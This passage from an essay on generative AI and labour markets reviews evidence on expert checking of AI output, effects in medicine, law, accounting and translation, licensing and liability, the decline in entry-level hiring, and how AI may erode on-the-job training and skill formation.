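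Experts may also miss AI's errors or replace right answers with wrong ones, which weakens the argument's claim that only experts can find the errors. Suppose AI is right on 83 of 100 cases. A doctor reviews them all, corrects 6 of the 17 errors, and wrongly overrules 8 of the 83 right answers. That leaves 81 cases right, slightly worse than AI alone. A better doctor who corrects 10 errors and wrongly overrules 2 right answers would get 91 right. Checking therefore raises the pay of people who correct more answers than they spoil, and they may be a small part of a profession.

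Demand for checking can also grow without employers hiring more experts. The software company gave much of its checking to AI. If AI reviewers keep improving, employers could need fewer human experts even as the volume of work rises.

None of these experiments involved an employer that required AI use. Participants had access to AI and were free to ignore its output. A mandate that also sets a deadline takes away some of that freedom, since an expert who has ten minutes to review a report can do little more than approve it.

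### Medicine

The figure of 83 cases in 100 comes from a study in *Science* (October 2026) of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the result. The system has several AI "doctors" that propose and debate diagnoses, then choose the next test, taking its cost into account. The researchers tried it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in simulations where the AI or a physician had to ask questions and order tests one step at a time.

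According to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the AI diagnosed 83% of cases correctly, while physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

In an earlier version of the study, the AI scored 85.5% and physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this version included only 21 physicians and barred them from using textbooks or consulting colleagues. The newer comparison partly answers this, since reference materials raised the physicians' score but left them far behind the AI. But the physicians were still generalists, and a hospital would normally send cases this hard to a specialist or a team. The study therefore shows that AI can do much better than a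 generalist on a specialist's cases, but not how it compares with a specialist.

In terms of the model, that suggests a change in who does which work within medicine. A generalist with AI could keep patients who would once have gone to a specialist, which would add a task to the generalist's job and make specialists somewhat less scarce. Autor and Thompson apply the same reasoning to nurse practitioners, who could take on diagnoses now reserved for doctors. If the law allows this, they expect doctors' pay to fall and nurse practitioners' pay to rise.

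It is less clear whether doctors can improve on the AI by checking it. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to it barely improved their median score, which was 76% with it and 74% without it, even though GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who lacked it. More recent models have widened the gap. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases. It still recommends using such models alongside doctors until trials with patients confirm the results. Microsoft has begun such a trial at a hospital in Boston.

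Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's job. A surgeon has to operate, and a family doctor has to persuade people to take their pills. If those tasks are as hard as diagnosis, handing diagnosis to AI won't let many more people become doctors.

### Law and accounting

Lawyers do a lot of writing of the kind AI does well, and the early evidence resembled that from customer support. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023) had 60 law students do legal tasks with and without GPT-4. It made nearly everyone faster, and where it improved quality, the weakest students gained most. In a 2025 trial with 127 students, Schwarcz and colleagues found that o1-preview, a stronger model, raised productivity by 34–140% on the tasks where it made a clear difference, but also led to more invented facts and sources. Students using a tool that looked up real legal sources had about as few of these errors as students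 working without AI.

Both trials used students, so they can't show whether experienced lawyers would gain less. The later trial suggests that how much lawyers need to check a tool's output depends on how the tool works. If software can confirm that a cited case exists, a lawyer no longer earns anything for looking it up. She may still earn a lot for judging whether the case helps her client, which is harder and which a court can settle only afterwards.

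Accounting has a longer record because computers began taking over its simpler tasks decades ago. The effect of automation there depends on the details of the job. In 1980, accounting clerks and payroll clerks had similar pay. According to Autor and Thompson, removing every routine task would have raised the expertise score of accounting clerks by about two standard deviations and lowered that of payroll clerks by about as much. An exposure score that only counted routine tasks would not show this difference.

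Generative AI seems to be removing accountants' easier tasks first. Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and examined records from small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI spent about 8.5% less of their time on data entry and more on clients and quality checks, and firms with AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. These results mostly compare people who had chosen to use AI with people who hadn't, so part of the difference may have existed already. In the model, this shift in tasks is associated with rising pay. The same software could lower pay for a payroll clerk, whose job may involve little besides data entry.

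### Translation

Translators are a hard case for the model. AI can draft a translation in seconds, but checking the draft against the original still requires knowing both languages. People therefore still do the hardest task, few newcomers can enter the field, and pay should rise.

Translators may not benefit from being able to check machine translations, because many clients skip the check. A hotel that wants its breakfast menu in German can publish the machine translation and hire nobody. This reduces the amount of work for translators but not the expertise it requires. In Autor and Thompson's data, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose jobs, but their pay did not clearly fall. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared US local labour markets in which the use of Google Translate grew at different rates. For each additional percentage point of use, translator employment grew about 0.7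 percentage points more slowly. This evidence concerns use by customers rather than translators, and it mostly predates today's AI.

Something similar happened to proofreaders when word processors began to catch spelling mistakes. Their number fell by 60% between 1980 and 2018, while their hourly pay rose by 44%, compared with 20% in other occupations. Translation could also become a small, well-paid profession that handles contracts, literature and medical records, where mistakes have serious consequences. That would be good for the translators who remained, but their average pay would not include the earnings of those who had to find other work.

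### Licensing and liability

A licence is legal permission to do certain work, and it can keep pay high after the skill has become common. In the invented job described earlier, a machine does the hardest task. Without a licensing requirement, 40 people qualify and pay falls to $33. If the law still admits only people who can pass an exam of difficulty 8, only 20 qualify, each produces a third more than before, and pay rises to $46. Customers then pay about 13% less than they did before the machine was introduced, but without the licensing requirement they would pay 39% less.

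A licence can have this effect even if it covers only one task in the bundle. If only a doctor may sign a prescription, a patient who already has the right diagnosis from an AI system still has to see a doctor. Professional bodies have an interest in keeping such rules, and Autor and Thompson expect medical bodies to resist giving nurse practitioners more authority. The rules also protect patients who can't tell good treatment from bad. The case for them becomes weaker if people with less training are equally safe when they use AI, which trials could establish.

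Licences stop protecting pay when customers can bypass them, as taxi passengers did with ride-hailing. People can already ask a chatbot for a simple will or an explanation of a blood test. Surgery and representation in court are much harder to get without a licensed professional. Licensing is therefore likely to protect pay longest for work that needs a licensed person's signature or physical presence. Translators have no such protection, apart from the minority who certify documents for courts and public offices.

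Liability is the duty to pay for harm caused by a mistake. It supports experts' pay because clients want somebody to answer for the work. Suppose an AI system's advice is wrong once in 1,000 cases and each error costs the client $200,000, so the expected loss is $200 per case. A client might pay a professional up to about that much to take on the risk, even if the professional never finds an error. Part of the money goes to the professional's insurer. The rest is payment for being responsible, though people can easily mistake it for payment for skill.

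This source of income depends on whether others are willing to take on the risk. If AI companies accepted liability for their products' advice, or insurers covered clients directly, professionals would have less to sell. For now, the person who signs the work is usually still responsible for it. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

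Required AI use can expose experts to more risk for the same salary. If an employer requires lawyers to draft with AI and expects twice as many documents from each, they have less time to check each document they sign. An experienced lawyer with other offers can demand higher pay for that risk or refuse to sign, but a newly qualified one probably can't.

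## Entry-level jobs

Newly qualified workers are in a weak bargaining position partly because a first job has become harder to find. Unemployment among recent US graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026) reports a rate of 5.7% by June, compared with 4.1% for all workers. Both graduate figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. One engineering graduate told Gaines that she had sent about 450 applications and had about 19 interviews without getting an offer.

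Many graduates blame AI. Their complaint combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI.
- AI is the reason.
- The employers hiring fewer young people are the ones that use AI.

Hiring in exposed occupations could fall for reasons other than AI, such as high interest rates. AI could also cause the fall even if the firms that use it hire as many juniors as before. Suppose a chain of shops starts writing its product descriptions with a chatbot and stops paying a copywriting agency. The agency stops hiring beginners, though it may never have bought an AI tool. The shops' hiring doesn't change, because they never employed copywriters.

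The studies of occupations measure exposure to AI, and the studies of firms measure whether a company bought AI or advertised for people to introduce it. None of them shows what happens to junior hiring when an employer makes AI use compulsory.

### What the payroll records show

The best evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, a payroll provider, to follow the same employers every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any one time. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

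The sample showed no sign of economy-wide job losses. Total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Employment grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22–25 did much worse in exposed occupations. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If 1,000 young people worked in exposed occupations at the start, growth of 10% would have brought the number to 1,100, but only 890 remained. The shortfall is:

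(1,100 − 890) ÷ 1,100 = 19%

Only about half of the shortfall in the study's headline figure is an actual fall in employment. The other half is growth that happened in less exposed occupations but not in more exposed ones. The figure is therefore larger than the share of jobs that disappeared, though the two are easy to confuse.

Exposed occupations employed about 57% of the young workers in the sample in November 2022, so the change for the whole age group was:

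0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% = −2%

Growth in less exposed occupations therefore made up for about two-thirds of the loss. This growth may not have helped graduates much, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates.

By contrast, the number of workers aged 35–49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Any explanation therefore has to account for why beginners lost ground while older workers did not.

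### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere.

Employers can reduce the number of workers aged 22–25 without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people than turn 26 each year. In a department with 40 workers in that age range, all of whom joined at 22, ten might turn 26 each year. If the department hires ten 22-year-olds a year, the number stays at 40. If it hires eight, the number falls by two a year for four years, then stays at 32.

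So a single cut in hiring can look like a decline that gets worse every year. The shortfall in the payroll data grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this growth as evidence against temporary causes. Some of it could be the delayed effect of earlier hiring cuts. In the invented department, one cut takes four years to have its full effect, and it would take less time if people also left for other reasons. If the gap in the payroll data is still widening well into 2027, employers must have kept cutting hiring.

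A general slowdown in hiring could also produce a gap like this. Graduates usually enter work at 22 or later, while many people in less exposed jobs start at 18 and are already employed when a slowdown begins. The researchers therefore looked at workers aged 18–21 and at occupations that mostly don't require a degree, and found a similar gap in both.

### Substitution and complementary use

The losses were largest in occupations where people use AI mainly as a substitute for their own work. The researchers measured this with data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its chatbot Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the AI. Among workers aged 22–25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's tendency to hand tasks over to AI. The gap was about 4 points for ages 26–30 and less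 than 1 point for people over 40.

Complementary use of AI had no clear relationship with young workers' employment. Among workers aged 41–49, each additional standard deviation of complementary use was associated with about 2.4 points more employment growth.

This is the study's best clue that AI matters, since there is no obvious reason for the effects of higher interest rates to match how people use a chatbot. It is not proof, because the conversations come from one company's customers, and work that is easy to hand to a chatbot may also be easy to send to a cheaper contractor abroad.

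Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces written knowledge, which beginners bring from university, more easily than knowledge gained on the job. Levy Yeyati and colleagues give much the same explanation for the falling return to schooling. If this explanation is right, how beginners acquire practical knowledge becomes a separate problem.

### The researchers' own cautions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not an estimate of what AI caused. The cause is hard to isolate partly because exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. Young workers in the most exposed fifth gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as office work continued through the pandemic. They have since lost about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022.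 The other 17 left them well below their starting position relative to the least exposed fifth, which a return to normal does not explain.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall in young workers' employment. Since November 2022, their employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap halves to 9 points when the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation. In a larger sample of firms with a shorter history, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance.

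Which figure is better depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the 18-point gap overstates AI's effect because it includes the effect of campus closures. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, accounting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and 9 points is too low. The payroll data can't show which explanation is true.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP payroll records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The two sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where a change in the survey's population weights explains part of the difference. The 19% shortfall is therefore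 plausible for large office-based employers but probably too high for the country as a whole.

Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so unemployment figures by occupation leave out graduates who have never had one. SIEPR calculates that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. These figures appear to show no problem in exposed occupations, but they also combine workers of all ages.

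Researchers also disagree about which occupations are most exposed to AI. Partly for that reason, a review from Brookings, a think tank in Washington, concludes that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. The payroll result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of measure, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and on each, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10–13%.

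### Job advertisements and the missing jobs

Job advertisements give an earlier signal than payrolls, because employers stop advertising before their headcount shrinks. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares the number of advertisements for occupations more and less exposed to AI in each quarter from 2018 to 2025.

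Job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell behind, but they started to do so before ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within these occupations, advertisements for junior and senior jobs followed roughly the same trend. The economists conclude that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause.

The early start is strong evidence that something besides AI reduced hiring in 2022. The levelling-off is weaker evidence against an effect of AI, because headcount can keep falling for years after hiring drops to a lower level.

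Advertisements for junior and senior jobs have moved in parallel, which conflicts with the idea that employers have turned against beginners in particular. This pattern can be reconciled with the payroll data, which record a worker's age but not the level of the position. When senior positions are scarce, experienced people apply for junior ones. Employers could then advertise as many junior jobs as before, relative to senior ones, but give more of them to people over 25, though nobody has shown that this happened.

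A more recent analysis, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, does find a decline in entry-level advertising. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the US labour market, and the group RAISE US published it in November 2026. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, the share had barely changed. The decline in those industries is modest. If the average share was 20%, for example, it would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

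The institute estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million that the 2005 to 2019 growth trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that the trend predicted but employers never added. The institute attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

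This count covers workers of all ages and doesn't test whether AI is responsible. It also assumes that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The institute mentions higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes.

### Interest rates and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. SIEPR cites two studies in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to decline between those dates. Higher rates make firms postpone expansion, most easily by hiring fewer entry-level workers.

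The payroll researchers' reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), points out that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. In their later paper, accounting for this sensitivity barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 17.9 points to 17.8. But the measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on software companies.

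In their reply, the researchers also accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the fall before 2024. When they compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm, as Azar and colleagues did with pay, the decline became noticeable only in 2024.

A later start makes AI a more believable cause, since few employers were using it for much in late 2022. However, the estimates from within firms have become less certain. In the August 2026 paper, they still point in the same direction, but their precision varies between samples and they are sensitive to how the researchers processed the data.

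Remote work could explain why beginners suffered more than their older colleagues. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told Gaines that employers are reluctant to hire someone they would have to train remotely. Remote work also lets them recruit experienced people from anywhere in the country. The New York Fed found that firms are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that remote work explained the rise in young graduates' unemployment better than AI did.

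Many remote jobs are also exposed to AI, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Accounting for remote work reduces the gap in the payroll data only from 18 points to about 15. More tellingly, young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and remote work can't explain that. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, nonetheless found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to their payroll records and didn't get the same result, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.

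### Whether firms that use AI hire fewer juniors

Anders Humlum co-wrote the Danish study that found no fall in employment at workplaces encouraging AI. He argues that if AI were replacing beginners, the firms using it most should be hiring fewer of them. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, tested this with 21,559 US firms that pay their bills through the financial company Ramp. They could see when each firm began paying for AI and how much it spent, and they took staff numbers from Revelio's online CVs.

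The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and classed the third of adopters that spent the most per employee as high-intensity. They used difference-in-differences to compare each adopter with firms of similar intensity that adopted later. Over the two years after adoption, high-intensity adopters had 12% more entry-level staff and about 10% more staff overall than the comparison firms. Lighter adopters showed no detectable change in either.

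The result is good evidence that heavy use of AI and junior hiring can go together, but it says little about the whole economy. The 1,664 heavy adopters were small, with an average of 27 employees, about ten of them entry-level. A 12% rise is therefore little more than one extra junior per firm, or about 2,000 in total. The 3,969 lighter adopters employed about 397,000 entry-level workers between them. The estimate for this group was a fall of 1.7%, which could easily be chance, but a real fall of that size would come to roughly 6,700 jobs. (These totals are rough, because the estimates describe the average firm.)

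It is also doubtful that AI caused all of the growth. Heavy adopters spent only about $34 per employee per month at first, yet their total headcount was an estimated 32% above the comparison firms' after 18 months. A start-up that has just raised money may well buy AI tools and hire people at the same time, and 34% of adopters had venture capital behind them, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. Comparing early adopters with later ones reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In two of the eleven months tested before adoption, entry-level headcount at heavy adopters already differed from the comparison group's. When Kharazian and colleagues analyzed industries separately, they found a statistically clear gain in total headcount only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies.

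Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 paper, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used Revelio's profiles and job advertisements for nearly 285,000 US firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build AI into its operations. Fewer people entered junior positions at the adopting firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this result as consistent with their own.

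The two studies define adoption so differently that both could be right. A company that recruits staff to integrate AI is probably reorganising work, whereas a 27-person start-up that buys a few subscriptions may only be helping its existing staff work faster. Either company could require employees to use the tools, but neither study recorded whether employers did so.

Managers report little effect so far. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that executives expected AI to reduce their headcount by 1.2% over three years. Even that small a cut would reduce the number of workers aged 22–25 by 12% if they made up a tenth of staff and bore all of it. Executives' explanations for past cuts are less useful than their forecasts because, as Brookings notes, blaming AI is less embarrassing than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic.

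The payroll study could not identify which employers use AI, because ADP removes their names. It found that young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. This supports a link with AI, although those states may also have more of the technology firms that overexpanded during the pandemic. It also doesn't show whether employers that use AI are hiring fewer junior workers or are taking business from other firms, which then hire fewer.

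### Why one study finds fewer jobs and another lower pay

When employers want fewer beginners, pay can fall enough that they still hire the same number, or pay can stay the same and some beginners go without a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a large change in young workers' employment and almost none in base pay. Azar and colleagues, in their US wage study, found lower starting pay in exposed occupations and no detectable fall in employment.

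The two findings on employment are compatible. If young workers make up a tenth of an exposed occupation, a 19% shortfall in their number lowers total employment by only about 2%. Azar and colleagues could not have detected a difference that small, because their margin of error was far too wide.

The findings on pay do conflict. In the payroll records, starting pay for young people shows no clear relationship with exposure, and for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. A change in who gets hired could hide a fall in pay. Suppose a firm used to hire five beginners at $50,000 and five stronger candidates at $60,000, an average of $55,000. It then cuts every offer by 5% and hires only one of the beginners:

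(1 × $47,500 + 5 × $57,000) ÷ 6 ≈ $55,400

Average starting pay has gone up slightly even though every candidate gets a lower offer than before.

The size of the employer may matter too. ADP's sample contains many large firms and few with under ten employees. Large firms often have fixed pay scales for graduates, so they may find it easier to hire fewer people than to offer each one less. A small firm that negotiates with every applicant can lower the offer instead.

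The datasets also measure pay differently. ADP records the base salary an employer pays but leaves out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed occupations. The salaries in Revelio's profiles are estimates, as Kharazian and colleagues note, so the wage study's figures for starting pay may be less accurate. That would not explain the smaller fall that Azar and colleagues also found in government pay data.

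AI may raise pay in some jobs and lower it in others. In Autor and Thompson's model, pay tends to rise when a machine takes over a job's easy tasks and to fall when it takes over the hard ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these effects may be cancelling out across occupations. There is stronger evidence that large employers are hiring fewer juniors than that they are paying the juniors they hire less.

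### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of junior hiring:

| Main cause | Where junior hiring should fall most |
|---|---|
| AI at the firms that use it | At each firm after it adopts AI, in the tasks it hands over |
| AI used by customers or rivals | At firms that lose business to AI users, whether or not they use it themselves |
| Higher interest rates | At firms that depend on credit, with a recovery as rates come down |
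| Remote work | In teams that work from home, including those with little exposure to AI |
| Pandemic over-hiring | At firms that expanded most in 2020–2022, until they are back to their earlier size |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover all employment at frequent intervals, with each worker's age and occupation. Such data would show whether the gap in the ADP sample exists nationally or whether the missing junior workers have found jobs at small firms outside the sample. To find the cause, researchers would also need to know when each firm adopted AI, what it uses AI for, where its teams work and how much it borrows. Records of total pay, including bonuses, would help resolve the conflict with the wage study.

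A large employer could provide the missing evidence on required use by making AI compulsory in some offices a year before others, in random order. Researchers could then compare how many juniors each office hired during that year. They would also need to track hiring at the firm's competitors, since some of the lost junior jobs might be there.

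## Learning on the job when AI does the junior work

A firm that hires fewer juniors also trains fewer experts. In law, accounting, medicine and many other professions, people learn much of the job by working for someone who already knows it. The junior accepts low pay, long hours and dull work, and a senior colleague teaches her in return. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) models this bargain. In the best contract, an apprentice works for little or nothing, and harder than would otherwise make sense, in exchange for training.

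### The training bargain

Suppose a law firm pays a junior $60,000 a year. In her first year she does routine work that brings in $80,000, and a senior lawyer spends time worth $40,000 teaching her. In her second year her work is more skilled and brings in $100,000, and she needs only $10,000 worth of teaching. After that she is fully trained and other firms will offer her the full value of her work, so her employer can't count on any further profit.

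Now AI learns to do the first-year work for $5,000. The junior's output hasn't changed, but the firm would no longer pay more than $5,000 for it. The firm's profit, in thousands of dollars, is:

| | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 − 60 − 40 = −20 | 100 − 60 − 10 = 30 | 10 |
| AI does the routine work | 5 − 60 − 40 = −95 | 100 − 60 − 10 = 30 | −65 |
| AI also raises her second-year output to 165 | 5 − 60 − 40 = −95 | 165 − 60 − 10 = 95 | 0 |

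In the second row, the firm stops hiring juniors. A junior could offer to make up the $65,000 herself, but she would then have to live on $27,500 a year. That might be a good investment if qualified lawyers earn far more, but few people could afford it, and she may struggle to borrow the money because a bank can't repossess her skills if she defaults.

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms hesitate to pay for general training because rivals can poach the people they train. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* argues that routine work used to solve this problem. A law firm could bill a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400–600 an hour and recover its costs before she left. Without that income, each firm does best to let other firms do the training and then hire the people they trained.

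If all firms hire trained people instead of training their own, there will soon be nobody to hire. A profession of 3,000 experts stays the same size if 100 retire and 100 newly trained people join each year. If firms trained only 60 a year, it would shrink to 2,960 after one year, which nobody would notice, but to 2,600 after ten.

### How much a senior has left to teach

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a senior who teaches a junior in exchange for work. The junior has no money and can leave at any time with what she has learned, so the senior spreads the teaching out to keep her working. AI does the simplest tasks almost free, which means she is useful only once she knows enough to outperform it. But AI may also make a fully trained person more productive. The outcome depends on what the authors call the *expertise leverage ratio*:

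output of a fully trained worker ÷ output of a junior who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72), the career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below *e*, the senior has less knowledge to sell and training gets shorter. If AI keeps improving, the career could collapse.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the junior works unpaid, but could leave whenever she likes and earn the full value of what she can already do. She stays only if finishing her training is worth at least as much to her. If she discounts future income at a rate of *r* a year, the senior can hold her knowledge down to this level:

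her output now = a trained worker's output × e^(−r × years left)

A short apprenticeship gives the senior few years of free work, but in a long one the junior starts out knowing very little, so her early work is worth little. The most profitable length for the senior is 1/r years, where r is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 20%, that is five years, and the junior's starting output is 1/e, or 37%, of a trained worker's. If AI alone can produce less than 37%, she produces more than AI from the start and the senior can train her as before. If AI can produce 60%, the senior has to teach her that much at the outset, and the remaining training will keep her for only about two and a half years.

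The model uses the ratio of what an expert produces with AI to what AI produces alone, so steady growth in the expert's output may not be enough to keep the ratio from falling. If AI alone produces $50,000 a year and an expert using it produces $150,000, the ratio is 3. If both figures rise by $50,000, the ratio drops to 2, though the expert still adds $100,000. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the floor and the ceiling of an apprenticeship. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for a real profession.

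### Who learns from whom

A profession can lose expertise even if every beginner still finds a job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) assumes that people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Each working expert needs more than one novice, so the best experts pass their skill on to several people, and average skill rises from one generation to the next.

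When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, the best experts hire fewer novices. The rest go to work for less skilled experts, learn less, and later teach less. Output rises immediately, because machines do the tasks better and the displaced novices allow more experts to operate. But growth is lower from then on. With the numbers Ide uses as an illustration, the effect after *t* periods is:

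output with automation ÷ output without it = 1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^t

The first factor is the gain from better machines, the second the gain from putting more experts to work, and the third the loss from worse teaching. Output is 68% higher at first, 19% higher after two periods, about the same after three and 16% lower after four. If a period lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate suggests, output stays higher for about thirty years. Whether the change is worthwhile therefore depends on how much weight we give later generations.

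Novices would pay the best experts to keep training places open, but they have no savings, can't borrow, and can't accept a wage below zero. The experts therefore ignore most of the future value of the training they cut.

There is some evidence that juniors learn from the people around them. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) at a large US company, where younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away, as Becker would have predicted. There is much less evidence that AI is pushing beginners toward weaker teachers. Ide cites only press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

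The model also assumes that practical knowledge passes only from person to person. If generative AI can teach the skills that experts can't put into words, or apply them itself, losing access to the best mentors would matter less.

### Reasons the bargain might survive

Ide's result reverses if AI lets the best experts run many more projects, because they might then take on more novices in total. It also reverses if AI creates enough valuable new tasks for novices. Ide thinks the decline in junior hiring so far looks more like displacement.

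Beginners may also learn faster with AI. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that agents in the customer-support study who had used the AI tool were still quicker when it broke down than they had been before using it. A firm that could train its junior in one year instead of two would save money on teaching, but it would also lose her cheap labour sooner.

Someone could also pay for the training directly. Kellogg Insight suggests that juniors could bear the cost by accepting lower pay for longer after they qualify. Silicon Continent suggests that competing firms could share the cost. Governments could subsidise it as well.

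A lack of training places, rather than of applicants, limits the supply of new experts. A shortage of experts should raise their pay, which should attract more beginners. But higher pay for experts creates places only if firms find it cheaper to train people than to hire them from competitors, and can keep the ones they train. Even then, new experts may not be ready until years after the shortage is noticed.

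Employers still see a need for juniors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports an experiment in which managers said they would be less willing to use AI in place of an entry-level hire when the tasks required judgement, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. In a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, described in McKinsey Quarterly, almost three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected AI to reduce it. But a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from.

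### Never learning, forgetting and not needing to know

A junior who keeps her job may still learn less if AI does the work she would have practiced on. A new lawyer who has always had AI draft her contracts, for example, may *never acquire* the skill of drafting. An experienced lawyer who stops drafting may instead *lose* it. But if AI drafts contracts reliably and nobody has to check or correct them, lawyers *no longer need* the skill, just as file clerks no longer need to punch cards.

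A low score on a test without AI doesn't distinguish between people who have lost a skill, people who never had it, and people who no longer need it. Those who have lost it may recover it with some practice, while those who never had it need to be taught from the beginning. If the skill is no longer needed, practising it is a waste of time. Whether a low score matters depends on how often people have to work without AI or judge its output, and on whether they judge it better than another AI system would.

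### Experiments on learning with AI

Most of the studies of learning cover people who were given access to AI by researchers, not workers whose employers required them to use it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) came closer to required use, because the instructions prompted one group to use the AI assistant. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library new to all of them. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

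The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
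| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

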